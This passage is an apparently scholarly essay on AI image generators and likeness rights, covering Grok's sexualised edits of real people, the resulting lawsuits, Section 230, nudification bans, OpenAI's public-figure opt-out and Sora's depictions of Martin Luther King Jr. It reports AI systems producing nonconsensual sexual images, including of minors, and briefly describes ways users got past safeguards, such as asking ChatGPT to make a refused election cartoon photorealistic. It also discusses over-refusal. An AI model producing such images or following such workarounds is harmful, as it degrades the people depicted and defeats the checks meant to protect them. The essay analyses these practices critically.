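Among the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, 60 per cent of conversations included a request to make someone's clothing more revealing, and 54 per cent included a request for a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit. A request could fall into several categories. Some 42 per cent asked Grok to remove clothing or expose more of the body, but that includes unbuttoning a shirt. In 20 per cent, the user asked for a different pose or camera angle, which can sexualise a person without showing more skin. A rule that prohibited only nudity would allow much of this, as would the Take It Down Act, which covers only nudity and sexually explicit content.

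These percentages probably make a nudity rule look weaker than it is, because they cover only pictures Grok made after January, when it may already have been refusing the most explicit requests. But in Bouchaud's data from before the restrictions, most people were also shown in bikinis or underwear.

The wrong in Grok's bikini edits is the loss of control that concerned Justice Cobb in *Pavesich*. Someone could object that the edits aren't degrading, since millions of people post photographs of themselves in bikinis and an invented bikini shows no more than a day at the beach would. But a woman who goes to the beach chooses to be seen that way. When a stranger replies to her graduation photograph with a picture of her in underwear, he makes that choice for her in front of the people she was talking to, and turns a conversation about her degree into one about her body. I would call that degrading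 even if every viewer knew that Grok made the picture.

Several other thresholds could replace nudity, such as a sexualised purpose. That test would cover the underwear and the bunny suit but still let a swimwear shop show its stock on a customer who asked. But users seldom state a purpose. Someone who types "Put her in a bikini" may be acting out of desire, contempt or boredom, and the woman has the same complaint in each case. A model can judge whether the finished picture presents her sexually more reliably than it can judge why the user wanted it.

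A rule against showing less clothing than the source photograph is easier to apply, because a model can compare the two pictures. It is also sensible, since the source shows how much the person chose to reveal on that occasion. But it would miss some sexualised edits and prohibit some that aren't sexual. One of the plaintiffs in the KQED report, a man from New Jersey, had posted a shirtless photograph before Grok altered it, so an edit could have sexualised him without removing anything. The rule would also prohibit a picture of the governors J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers, which xAI has used in court to show how far a ban on undressing might reach. They wear very little in it, but the joke isn't sexual.

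The subject's objection is the best evidence that consent is missing. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote under a picture of herself on January 5. By then the picture was public, and people can't object to images they haven't heard of. If an objection were enough, politicians could veto any caricature they disliked. An objection works better as a reason to delete a picture and refuse further edits of the same person. But in a 2024 audit cited by Fontana and colleagues, X removed none of the test images within three weeks when they were reported as non-consensual nudity, though it promptly removed those reported for copyright infringement.

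Posting the result in reply to the subject makes an edit worse, because it confronts the victim with the picture and shows it to her friends. This resembles the deliberate cruelty that the tort of intentional infliction of emotional distress is meant to address. But posting a reply can't be the threshold for sexual degradation, since someone may reply to a friend's photograph by adding a party hat, and a sexual picture made in Grok's app can harm its subject without being posted as a reply.

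The most useful parts of these tests combine into one question: does a realistic edit present an identifiable person sexually, through clothing, pose, changes to the body or props, in a way the source photograph did not? This covers the underwear and a sexualised edit of the shirtless man, but not the sumo wrestlers. It needs an exception for people who consent, but a company that couldn't verify consent would lose little by refusing, since only 57 of the 1,526 confirmed requests came from users who presented themselves as the person in the picture.

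"Sexualised" seems less a matter of taste than "outrageous", the standard that Chief Justice Rehnquist rejected. Three of the researchers independently judged 200 of the conversations, and their agreement on whether the user had requested intimate imagery scored 0.725, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some disagreements arose because images were missing, but others were about whether a picture was intimate. Three colleagues working from the same instructions should also agree more than strangers would.

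Edits of politicians are harder to classify. One user asked Grok to put Donald Trump in a gothic bunny costume. Fontana and colleagues counted the result as abuse, but it may have been ridicule of a president. If so, a company could offer a drawing instead, as with the parody of Falwell.

None of this weighing applies to children. A model must refuse every sexual image of a minor, regardless of purpose, label or claimed consent, and it should refuse when it can't tell whether the person is an adult. xAI's policy already prohibited sexualising children when Grok posted pictures of minors in minimal clothing, as Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on January 2, so the failure was in enforcement.

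### The lawsuits

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on January 15. She says Grok altered real photographs of her, some from her childhood, and that the company didn't take the results down when she asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) lists defective design, defective manufacture, negligence and unjust enrichment among her claims. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to sue there. Her lawyers called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026).

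Three girls from Tennessee, one of them now an adult, filed a proposed class action in California in March over sexual images of them as minors. Their complaint, *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026), contains thirteen counts. Four rest on federal statutes about child sexual abuse material and trafficking. Most of the others concern negligence, defective design, unfair competition and public nuisance. Only two come from the dignitary torts described earlier: intentional infliction of emotional distress and California's statutory right of publicity, which is related to appropriation. The plaintiffs don't plead defamation, false light, disclosure of private facts or intrusion, although they say the images deprived them of their "privacy, dignity, and personal safety".

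The plaintiffs' lawyers made an understandable choice, because product liability lets them argue about precautions. The complaint lists several as standard in the industry, such as filtering sexual material out of training data and checking pictures before users see them. A jury could find Grok defective for lacking these without deciding whether its pictures insulted anyone. In cases about adults, though, a court must still address dignity, because it can't say that a filter should have stopped a picture until it has decided which pictures are wrongful.

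*Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, July 2026) reported that new plaintiffs had joined a suit against SpaceXAI and Stability AI, another maker of image generators, over sexual images of them as children. Another proposed class action, filed in August, alleges that xAI reuses Grok's abusive pictures to train it (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*).

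Judges have so far ruled mainly on procedure rather than on whether xAI wronged anyone. In the case that includes the South Carolina woman, Judge P. Casey Pitts let the plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms in July because he found their fear of retaliation reasonable (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that on September 28 he declined to pause the case or move it to Texas.

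### Who made the picture?

xAI's most powerful defence may be Section 230. The statute shields online services only for content that someone else provided, not for content that the company itself helped to create or develop, so much depends on who made the pictures.

St. Clair's complaint describes what Grok generates as "xAI's own creation", according to The Verge's *Ashley st clair elon musk grok undressing lawsuit* (2026). The Tennessee plaintiffs add that an image model starts from visual static and refines it step by step, and that the user controls none of those steps after writing the prompt. But an X spokesperson said that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it (TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* (2026)). In July xAI went further and sued a user (Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being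 Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026)).

The user and xAI can both be responsible, just as a painter can be liable for a libellous painting that a customer commissioned. The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument on Section 230, because the user supplies a photograph and a few words while xAI's model supplies the invented body. A federal trial judge in California took a similar view in March 2026 in *Bouck v. Meta*, where plaintiffs said that Facebook's generative AI had helped a fraudulent advertiser improve its advertisements. The judge held that Section 230 didn't protect that help, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog, though the plaintiffs lost anyway. In a companion case the same day, the judge treated Facebook's algorithmic promotion of advertisements as protected.

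 Grok's edits look much more like the first case than the second, but a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

In August 2026, the federal appeals court that covers California held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (opinion by Judge Nguyen) that a company can't immediately appeal a ruling that denies it Section 230 immunity. If xAI lost this point early, it would probably have to go through the rest of the case before it could appeal, or settle.

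Whether xAI is also the speaker, with First Amendment rights in the pictures, is a separate question. Claiming Grok's pictures as its own expression would weaken the company's Section 230 defence. xAI does better to call Grok a tool through which users express themselves, which supports both the Section 230 and First Amendment defences. That description is harder to defend because xAI decides which pictures Grok will make, and it showed in January that it could change that decision within days.

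### Laws against the tools

Regulators in several countries responded in January by opening investigations, and the European Commission began a formal one under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act the same month and sent it to the House. The bill would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them, adding a civil claim to the criminal penalties in the Take It Down Act. The British government had already announced plans to ban nudification tools, and in March the European Parliament voted to add a similar ban to the EU's AI Act.

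Bans on tools that undress people in photographs have to define which tools they cover. A ban limited to apps built for that purpose misses Grok, which does many other things, while a ban on any tool capable of it reaches most image editors.

Minnesota took the broader approach, passing a ban in May 2026 with one legislator voting against it, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The law took effect on August 1 and applies to companies whose apps or websites let users make such images. xAI sued, arguing that the law could cover shirtless men, harmless pictures of people in swimwear and the two governors as sumo wrestlers. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), though largely unsympathetic to the company, also describes the law as too broadly drafted.

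Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to suspend Minnesota's AI nudification law. In his second ruling, on September 4, he found that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm, and he did not decide the First Amendment question (MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026)). A federal appeals court has since sided with xAI and paused the law, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

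The penalties would matter as much as the definition. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access or download, and xAI calculated that 100,000 images would cost a company $50 billion. Because the law imposes no penalty for refusing a lawful picture, a company would have good reason to refuse pictures of sumo wrestlers as well as pictures of people in underwear.

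## OpenAI's opt-out for public figures: who counts as public

A rule against pictures that undress people can apply to presidents and students alike, because neither has agreed to be shown in underwear. For most other pictures, fame matters. Few people would object to a realistic picture of a prime minister on a tightrope, but a neighbour might reasonably complain about being shown the same way. OpenAI's older image generators refused to depict public figures at all, but in 2025 the company began to allow such pictures unless the person asked to be left out.

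### The change of March 2025

OpenAI's older DALL·E image generators used technical blocks meant to stop every picture of a public figure. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and other leading politicians in the month before the 2024 US election. The blocks prevented harmless caricature as well as deception. They also gave public figures more protection than anyone else, although tort law gives them the least.

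On March 25, 2025, OpenAI released an image generator built into GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) explains that the generator could often depict a public figure from a written prompt alone, and that the company decided not to block this for adult public figures. Instead, it would apply the safeguards it used when people edited uploaded photographs. These included trying to block erotic, violent and hateful material, and any photorealistic picture of a public figure who was a minor. Adult public figures could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI called this approach "more fine-grained" than its earlier block on depicting public figures and hoped it would make room for educational, historical, satirical and political speech.

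Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, gave fuller reasons in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, published on her Substack, reservoirsamples. She thought staff at AI companies fixate on the worst thing a user might do and undervalue ordinary jokes and memes, partly because nobody sees the pictures that a refusal prevents. She wrote that public figures were tricky because news, satire and the interests of the person shown overlap. OpenAI did not want to be "the arbiters of who is 'important enough'", so it created an opt-out list that "anyone who can be depicted by our models" could join.

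That wording treats people as public if the generator can draw them from their names, which depends largely on how many captioned photographs of them were in its training data. This test roughly tracks fame, but it might include a woman whose photograph became a meme against her will and exclude a powerful judge who avoids cameras. In a comment on Jang's post, a reader asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures, whose faces the generator has never learned.

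OpenAI dealt with those people mainly through a stricter rule about photographs. Its *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, last updated in July 2025, bars users from editing a picture of "any real individual without their explicit consent" and from creating pictures to impersonate, harass, intimidate or otherwise harm someone. The next paragraph offers public figures the opt-out form.

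The consent rule therefore depended on how the user made the picture. A written prompt could produce a public figure who had not opted out, but an edit required the person's agreement first, even if they were famous. A satirist could request a picture of the president in a clown's nose but could not add the nose to a press photograph. The distinction makes little sense for presidents but more for everyone else, because users need a photograph to depict someone the generator can't draw from a name alone.

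The rule binds users, though, and the software can't detect whether they have obeyed it. The addendum's safeguards for edits of "photorealistic uploads of people" show that OpenAI expected such edits. In its guide to making images, OpenAI advises people who depict someone real to upload a reference photograph for accuracy and to make sure they have permission.

### The rules in force in December 2026

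OpenAI's *Usage policies*, effective November 20, 2026, prohibit using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". They also prohibit defamation, harassment, impersonation and "non-consensual intimate content". None of these rules distinguishes public figures from anyone else.

The phrase about authenticity comes close to the test that the Harris video suggested, whether an ordinary viewer would take the depiction for a recording, but "could" is a lower threshold than "would". Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, describes AI-generated images as all but impossible to tell from genuine ones, so if only the look of the picture counts, the rule covers almost every realistic depiction. It covers much less if the absurdity of the scene or a label counts too. The second reading is better, because under the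 first OpenAI could simply have prohibited realistic likenesses without mentioning authenticity.

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, come closer to doing that. Users may not use the features that accept pictures and videos "to reproduce the likeness of any person without express consent and all necessary rights". The rule has no exception for labeled content or famous people. A similar rule covers OpenAI's tool for creating synthetic voices, whose customers must also disclose that the speech is AI-generated. Someone who used that tool to clone Harris's voice for a parody without consent would break the rule even if every listener recognized the parody.

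The opt-out appears in neither document, and OpenAI's *Terms & policies*, an index of its rules, does not list the page that offered the opt-out form. OpenAI's *Images in ChatGPT*, a help page, explains how to report a picture but not how to prevent one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) also omits the opt-out, and treats convincing political, sexual or otherwise sensitive deepfakes of real people as violations. OpenAI may still honour the form, but someone reading the current rules would not learn that it exists.

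The same system card shows that OpenAI sorts these harms loosely. Its safety tests have separate categories for sexual, hateful and political pictures. "Fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" go into a leftover category with religious satire and attempts to trick the safeguards. That category may include both pictures that deceive and pictures that humiliate someone without deceiving anyone, so a single score can't show which problem the safeguards catch.

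Under a separate rule for elections, ChatGPT has since October 2026 drawn scenes of election interference, or scenes that may discourage voting, as cartoons instead of photorealistic pictures (OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026)). This is a sensible compromise if the only worry is deception, because a cartoon can make the same comment without looking like evidence. The rule does not protect someone whom the cartoon degrades, and many of these scenes show no identifiable person. Pearl (2026), in *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, asked for a picture of an unnamed person dumping ballots outside a church in Duluth. ChatGPT drew a cartoon, then made it photorealistic when he asked. It refused when a CNET reporter tried the same approach with another scene.

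### Gertz and the reasons for treating people differently

The American law on who counts as public comes mostly from *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974). Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a young man killed by a policeman. A magazine of the John Birch Society, a far-right group, called Gertz a communist, implied that he had a criminal record and accused him of helping to frame the officer. The accusations were false. The lower courts held that Gertz had to prove actual malice because the article dealt with a public issue. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four, and a second jury later awarded him $400,000.

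Justice Powell, writing for the majority, based the rule on who was defamed rather than the topic of the statement. **All-purpose public figures** have such wide fame or influence that they must prove actual malice whatever the false statement concerns. **Limited-purpose public figures** have entered or been drawn into a particular controversy and must prove actual malice only for statements connected with it. Everyone else is a **private person**, who can recover for actual losses by proving a lesser degree of fault, such as carelessness, if state law permits. Powell counted Gertz as a private person, although Gertz was active in civic life and had published books. No one on the jury panel had heard of him.

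Powell gave two reasons for the distinction. Public figures can usually reach an audience to correct a falsehood, and most have chosen a role that invites scrutiny. He considered the second reason more important. He thought people could become public figures through no action of their own, but that this would be exceedingly rare.

These grades don't carry over neatly to dignitary harm, because they determine how careful a speaker must be about facts, and even a private person has no defamation claim without a false statement. The first reason also fails when nobody is deceived. A teacher who announces that a humiliating video is fake only repeats what viewers have read on its label, and the humiliation remains. The second reason works better, since people who seek office can expect ridicule of how they use it. Seeking office is a much weaker reason to expect sexual pictures, which in most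 cases have nothing to do with the office.

### Three people and a dog's bowl

Users might ask for a realistic, labelled picture of someone eating from the dog's bowl in the earlier example. Three possible subjects for that picture show where OpenAI's rules and the *Gertz* grades diverge.

The first is a head of state. The picture shows her eating from a bowl held by a foreign leader, an ordinary way to accuse a politician of servility. She is a public official and an all-purpose public figure, and *Hustler* protects the picture because it makes no false statement of fact. OpenAI's March 2025 policy would have allowed it unless she had opted out. That exception is the weakest part of the policy because it lets the person with the most power, and the most staff to handle an opt-out, veto ridicule of her conduct in office. Under the current usage policies, the label and the absurd scene should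 both prevent any confusion about authenticity. But if the user uploads a press photograph to get her face right, the service terms require her express consent, and she will not give it.

The second is an airline passenger who makes headlines for a week after demanding a seat for her dog. News coverage alone does not make her a public figure. In *Wolston v. Reader's Digest* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a man had not become one merely because the press covered his failure to appear before a grand jury investigating Soviet spies. If the passenger gives interviews and campaigns for the rights of dogs on aeroplanes, she probably becomes a limited-purpose public figure. A picture of her with a dog's bowl would then relate to the dispute she joined, unlike a picture of her drunk at a wedding. OpenAI's rules do not make this distinction, because an opt-out covers every subject or none.

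In 2025 the generator probably could not have depicted her from its training data, since she became news after it was trained. That safeguard is weaker now because ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, can search the live web while making an image, according to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026). This may let it depict people who only recently became news.

A test based on what the generator can draw is also circular. If thousands of people make pictures of the passenger, those pictures may enter the training data of the next generator, which will then be able to draw her by name. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a senator who had mocked a scientist's research grant. It held that people accused of defamation cannot defend themselves by pointing to attention they created.

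The third is a chemistry teacher unknown outside his town. State courts disagree about whether public school teachers are public officials. Connecticut's highest court held in *Kelley v. Bonney* (1992) that they are, while Virginia's held in *Richmond Newspapers v. Lipscomb* (1987) that the teacher in that case was not. Even in Connecticut, his status would affect only statements about his work. The dog's bowl has nothing to do with his teaching, and a pupil who asks for the picture probably just wants the class to laugh at the teacher.

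The generator can't draw the teacher from his name, so the pupil uploads a photograph from the school's website. The consent rule gives the right answer here, although the authenticity rule does not apply and the picture is neither erotic nor violent. The prohibition on harassment may also cover the picture, but a single picture made as a joke is a doubtful case. The pupil can still get round the consent rule by describing the teacher's red beard, green cardigan and thick glasses. Classmates may recognise him, but nothing in the request shows that the picture depicts a real person.

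### What other developers prohibit

Other companies' written rules mostly depend on what the user does rather than on how public the person depicted is. The December 2024 version of Google's generative AI policy prohibits impersonating anyone, living or dead, without disclosure and in order to deceive. It also prohibits non-consensual intimate imagery and harassing or insulting people, and it allows exceptions for artistic, educational and documentary work. A disclosed fake of the teacher would break the rule on insults but not the one on impersonation. Applied literally, the rule on insults would also prohibit the parody of Falwell, so whether the parody is allowed depends on how broadly Google applies the artistic exception.

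xAI's current policy makes no exception for fame either. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama 4 models (2025) prohibits defamatory images, harassment and impersonation without consent or legal right.

The community guidelines of Midjourney, a popular image generator, are unusual in mentioning public figures explicitly. They have prohibited offensive or inflammatory images of public figures and celebrities. Adobe's guidelines for its generative tools prohibit content that violates other people's privacy, copyright or similar rights. Its stock-picture marketplace also requires contributors to hold a signed release for AI images based on an identifiable person. The release rule began for commercial reasons, since buyers want pictures they can use in advertisements without being sued.

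The table shows which harm each rule mainly addresses. Those judgements are inferences from the wording, not the companies' own descriptions.

| Developer | Rule | Mainly protects against | Does fame matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No likeness without consent that could confuse authenticity | Deception | No |
| OpenAI | No defamation | Reputational loss | No |
| OpenAI | No harassment or non-consensual intimate content | Indignity | No |
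| OpenAI | Express consent to reproduce a likeness from a picture, or a voice | All four harms, if users obey | No |
| OpenAI | Opt-out (2025) | All four harms, for those who use it | Yes, it protects public figures more |
| Google | No undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive | Deception | No |
| Google | No intimate imagery without consent, harassment or insults | Indignity | No |
| xAI | No undressing or sexual depiction | Indignity | No |
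| xAI | No defamatory or false light portrayals | Reputational loss and deception | No |
| Meta | No impersonation without consent or legal right | Deception | No |
| Meta | No defamatory images | Reputational loss | No |
| Meta | No harassment | Indignity | No |
| Midjourney | No offensive images of public figures | Indignity | Yes, it protects public figures more |
| Adobe | No violation of privacy or similar rights | Indignity and commercial loss | No |
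| Adobe | Signed release for stock pictures of identifiable people | Commercial loss | No |

Where fame matters in these rules, it increases protection, which is the reverse of *Gertz*. The companies' motive is understandable, since famous people attract more requests and can afford lawyers. But a picture that insults a politician is more likely to have a political point than one that insults a chemistry teacher. A rule like Midjourney's blocks the satire that the American courts were most anxious to protect, and it doesn't protect the teacher unless another rule covers him.

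Written rules also matter only as far as companies enforce them. xAI said it would suspend users who had Grok undress people in images, but *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) found that the company had done little to stop them.

### Text, fiction and the model's own judgement

OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, also publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

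OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a commitment to protect "individuals’ privacy in their interactions with AI", a phrase that fits users better than the people they want to depict. More specific rules cover third parties. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the February 2025 version, including one on protecting people's privacy and another on not engaging in abuse. The privacy rule allowed the model to give out a public official's office telephone number but not a personal one. The abuse rule prohibited it from helping with targeted harassment of private individuals or protected groups.

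These two rules come closest to *Gertz* of anything in the companies' documents. The privacy rule resembles the category of limited-purpose public figure, because it allows content about an official's public role but not about the rest of that person's life. However, both rules were written with text in mind, and neither settles whether a realistic picture of an official is acceptable.

The same version of the Model Spec gave fiction more room, allowing erotica and gore in appropriate contexts, but it left open what the model should do when asked for an erotic story about a real senator. The current usage policies may answer that question, because they apply to text as well as images and prohibit non-consensual intimate "content", whereas OpenAI's page on images in July 2025 prohibited non-consensual intimate "imagery". On a natural reading, "content" includes a written sexual fantasy about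 a real person. OpenAI is free to refuse such stories, but the reason can't be realism, which best distinguished sexual deepfakes from writing. The reason would have to be that the company does not want to help one person treat another as sexual material in any medium.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, relies much more on judgement. It has few absolute prohibitions, one of which covers sexual material involving children. Claude is otherwise meant to weigh considerations such as creative expression, privacy and the prevention of harm. The constitution lists refusing to engage with fiction as a familiar error of overcautious models. Its strict honesty standards apply to Claude's sincere assertions, so an invented speech in a senator's voice is not a lie if everyone involved understands that it is satire.

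This approach could in principle reach the right answer in all three dog's bowl cases, because the model could base its decision on what the picture implies about the head of state, the passenger or the teacher. But a satirist can't predict how Claude will weigh privacy against expression, and Rehnquist objected to "outrageous" partly because it was similarly unpredictable.

### Pictures that the subject never sees

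An opt-out gives people a right of control only if they know about it. In April 2025, the University of Technology Sydney observed that Australian politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could (UTS, 2025). If politicians with press offices didn't know about the opt-out, a woman who became a meme in 2014 is unlikely to know about it.

By September 2026 people were creating more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's image models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Users make these images in private conversations, so she would normally learn of a picture of herself only after someone had circulated it. Opting out at that point can prevent new pictures but not recall the first. She would then have to repeat the process with every other company that offers an opt-out. To enforce her choice, OpenAI would also need some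 way to recognise her, at least by name and probably by face, so she might have to give the company more information about herself to stop it from depicting her.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* reports that OpenAI has criticised opt-out proposals in the copyright debate as difficult to implement. Creative industries object to opt-outs because they make the person affected do the work of preventing the use. That objection applies equally well to the use of people's faces.

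The best defence of the policy is that the opt-out was never its only protection. OpenAI banned erotic and hateful pictures of anyone, including people who had never heard of the company. The people least able to object were therefore already protected against sexual deepfakes, where they most needed protection. The opt-out covered the remaining pictures, many of which were harmless or fair comment on public life.

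The alternative is an opt-in, which treats silence as refusal. OpenAI chose this for its video app Sora. Until the company closed the app in April 2026, Sora blocked depictions of public figures who had not agreed to appear (OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026)). An opt-in protects people who don't know that anyone wants to depict them, but it prevents most satire, because few politicians will agree to be mocked.

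Neither default suits everyone, but the categories in *Gertz* suggest which default should apply to whom. The teacher's silence should count as refusal, because he should not have to do anything to stay out of realistic pictures. The passenger's silence should also count as refusal, except for pictures about the dispute she chose to join. The head of state's silence should count as permission, and her objection should not be enough to stop ridicule of how she governs. The opt-out is then modestly useful for famous people who hold no power, such as actors and athletes, who may reasonably want to stay out of strangers' holiday pictures or advertisements without having to prove that each one demeans them.

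## Sora and Martin Luther King Jr.: what consent covers and who speaks for the dead

In September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with synchronised sound, inside a social app for making and sharing short clips. OpenAI meant the app to show living people only if they had opted in. The dead could not opt in, and in the first weeks users put Martin Luther King Jr., John F. Kennedy, Princess Diana and many others into invented scenes without asking anyone's permission.

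### A likeness with settings

People who joined Sora recorded their voices and their faces from several angles, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*. The app could then put them into new videos. OpenAI called this stored likeness a "cameo", then renamed it a "character" after the company Cameo won a legal challenge, iAfrica reports.

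The owner of a cameo chose who could use it and could withdraw that permission at any time. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) explains that owners could also see every video containing their likeness, including other people's unpublished drafts, and delete any they disliked. They could set preferences for how the likeness behaved, such as always wearing a fedora.

These settings controlled who could use a likeness much more precisely than what they could do with it. A woman who opened her cameo to her friends might still be dismayed by the scene one of them chose, and her main remedy was to delete the video. By March 2026, OpenAI let users turn on stricter limits, which restricted major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations.

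For everyone else, OpenAI promised in its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) to block videos of real people who had not consented through a cameo. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, the filters stopped 98.4 per cent of the unsafe sexual videos that used someone's likeness and wrongly blocked 2.4 per cent of the acceptable ones. Outside the tests, some people appeared without opting in, including the actor Bryan Cranston, and OpenAI responded by strengthening its safeguards for voices and likenesses, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). Popp, in *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*, mentions students near Philadelphia who secretly uploaded pictures of their teachers to make mocking videos.

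In March 2026 OpenAI announced that users could make videos from photographs of family and friends. The uploader attested that the people in the photographs had agreed, so they did not have to record anything themselves. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to videos using characters. That was sensible, since an uploader's word is much weaker evidence of consent than a recording made by the person shown.

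### King in the grocery store

Taken literally, the system card's promise to block "real people" covered King. But users made realistic videos of him stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from the police and saying crude or racist things, and the clips spread across social media. His daughter Bernice King wrote "Please stop" on X. She objected that people were using his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way, according to Fortune (2025).

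On October 16, OpenAI and King's estate issued a joint statement, quoted at length in *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* (Graves, 2025). At the estate's request, OpenAI had paused all depictions of King while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. The company recognised "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but believed that those figures and their relatives should have the final say. Estates and authorised representatives could ask OpenAI to keep a person out of Sora.

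OpenAI thus gave the dead roughly the opt-out it had already offered living public figures in ChatGPT's image generator, but someone else had to use it for them, which favours people who left an organised estate. It was unclear how many of the dead the offer covered. Particle.news' *Families Denounce Sora Deepfakes as OpenAI Moves to Rein In AI Video* describes it as applying to "recently deceased" public figures, yet King had been dead for 57 years. Tom's Guide noted that videos of Kennedy and the physicist Stephen Hawking were still circulating after OpenAI blocked depictions of King.

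The King family's complaint was almost entirely about dignity, since Bernice King objected to how Sora's videos treated her father. Deception explains little of it, because OpenAI put a visible watermark on the videos and few viewers can have believed that King had robbed a grocery store. The complaint is still difficult to treat as a case of dignitary harm because King was dead when the videos demeaned him.

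OpenAI never had to work out a lasting rule, because it closed the app on April 26, 2026. *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, published by OpenAI, gives September 24 as the last day for developers who used the model in their own software. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to save computing power and narrow its focus. In October OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up that makes AI video tools for film production, according to 新浪网's *消息称OpenAI计划“复活”Sora* (2026), which cites a report by The Information. A new owner would have to decide whether to block depictions of King.

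### What a person agrees to

Consent is a defence to most torts, but it covers only the conduct that someone agreed to, or conduct substantially the same. A patient who agrees to surgery on one ear can sue the surgeon for operating on the other. People can also limit their consent to a time, a place or a purpose, and anyone who exceeds the limit acts without consent. Justice Cobb applied this principle to pictures in *Pavesich* when he wrote that a waiver extends only as far as its purpose implies.

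Rothman is careful about what she herself consents to. When Popp asked her permission to record an interview, she first asked whether the recording was for his personal use and whether he would post it anywhere. He writes that 95 per cent of people simply say yes.

Her caution makes sense because others can now use a recording of someone to make pictures that person never considered. A woman who lets a friend use her photograph to make a video of her surfing has agreed only to that video. If he then uses the same photograph to make a video of her begging for money, he has decided for her how she will appear, and her earlier consent doesn't make the second video any less degrading.

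People can usually withdraw consent for the future, unless they have given up that power in a contract. A model who has signed a release and taken the fee, for example, generally can't make the company destroy its catalogue. Withdrawing consent also doesn't make earlier conduct wrongful. Sora's rules were more generous, because people could revoke access to their likeness for any reason and delete videos that others had made with permission. But deleting a video from the app didn't remove copies that people had already downloaded.

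American courts don't always enforce the scope of consent, partly because copyright law can override state publicity rights. In *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the copyright owner of a singer's recording could license it for use in a new song without asking her. In *Ahn v. Midway* (1997), martial artists who had performed for one edition of a video game couldn't stop the company from using their performances in another. By contrast, No Doubt's claim against Activision went ahead because the game used digital copies of its members in ways that the band's contracts did not allow.

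In a more recent case, *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), two voice actors said that Lovo, a text-to-speech company, paid them for recordings it promised to use "for research purposes only", then cloned their voices and offered them to its customers. A federal judge in New York let the actors pursue claims under the privacy statute that the state passed after *Roberson*. Rothman expects many more disputes in which a person agreed to one use but not another. She also warns that the terms of service of X and Instagram are broad enough for the companies to claim permission to alter whatever people upload.

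### An underwear advertisement

Molly Tranchin, a Dallas influencer with about 400,000 followers, sued the underwear company EBY in a federal court in California on June 9, 2026. She had been a paid ambassador since May 2024, according to *Dallas Influencer Sues Over Apparel Company’s Deepfake, Partially Nude Instagram Post* (Casady, 2026). The complaint gives only her side, and EBY did not immediately respond to reporters.

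Tranchin says she gave the lingerie brand EBY a tasteful promotional video in October 2025. Hoodline's *Dallas Influencer Says Lingerie Brand's AI Edit Left Her Exposed* (2026) reports that the contract let her keep ownership of the video and allowed EBY one round of reasonable edits. EBY allegedly used AI to make her breasts appear visible through one of its sheer bras and posted the result without her approval. The company could also publish directly through her Instagram account, according to The Fashion Law's *What Happens When a Brand Uses AI to “Alter” Influencer Content?* (2026), so her followers thought she had posted the altered video herself.

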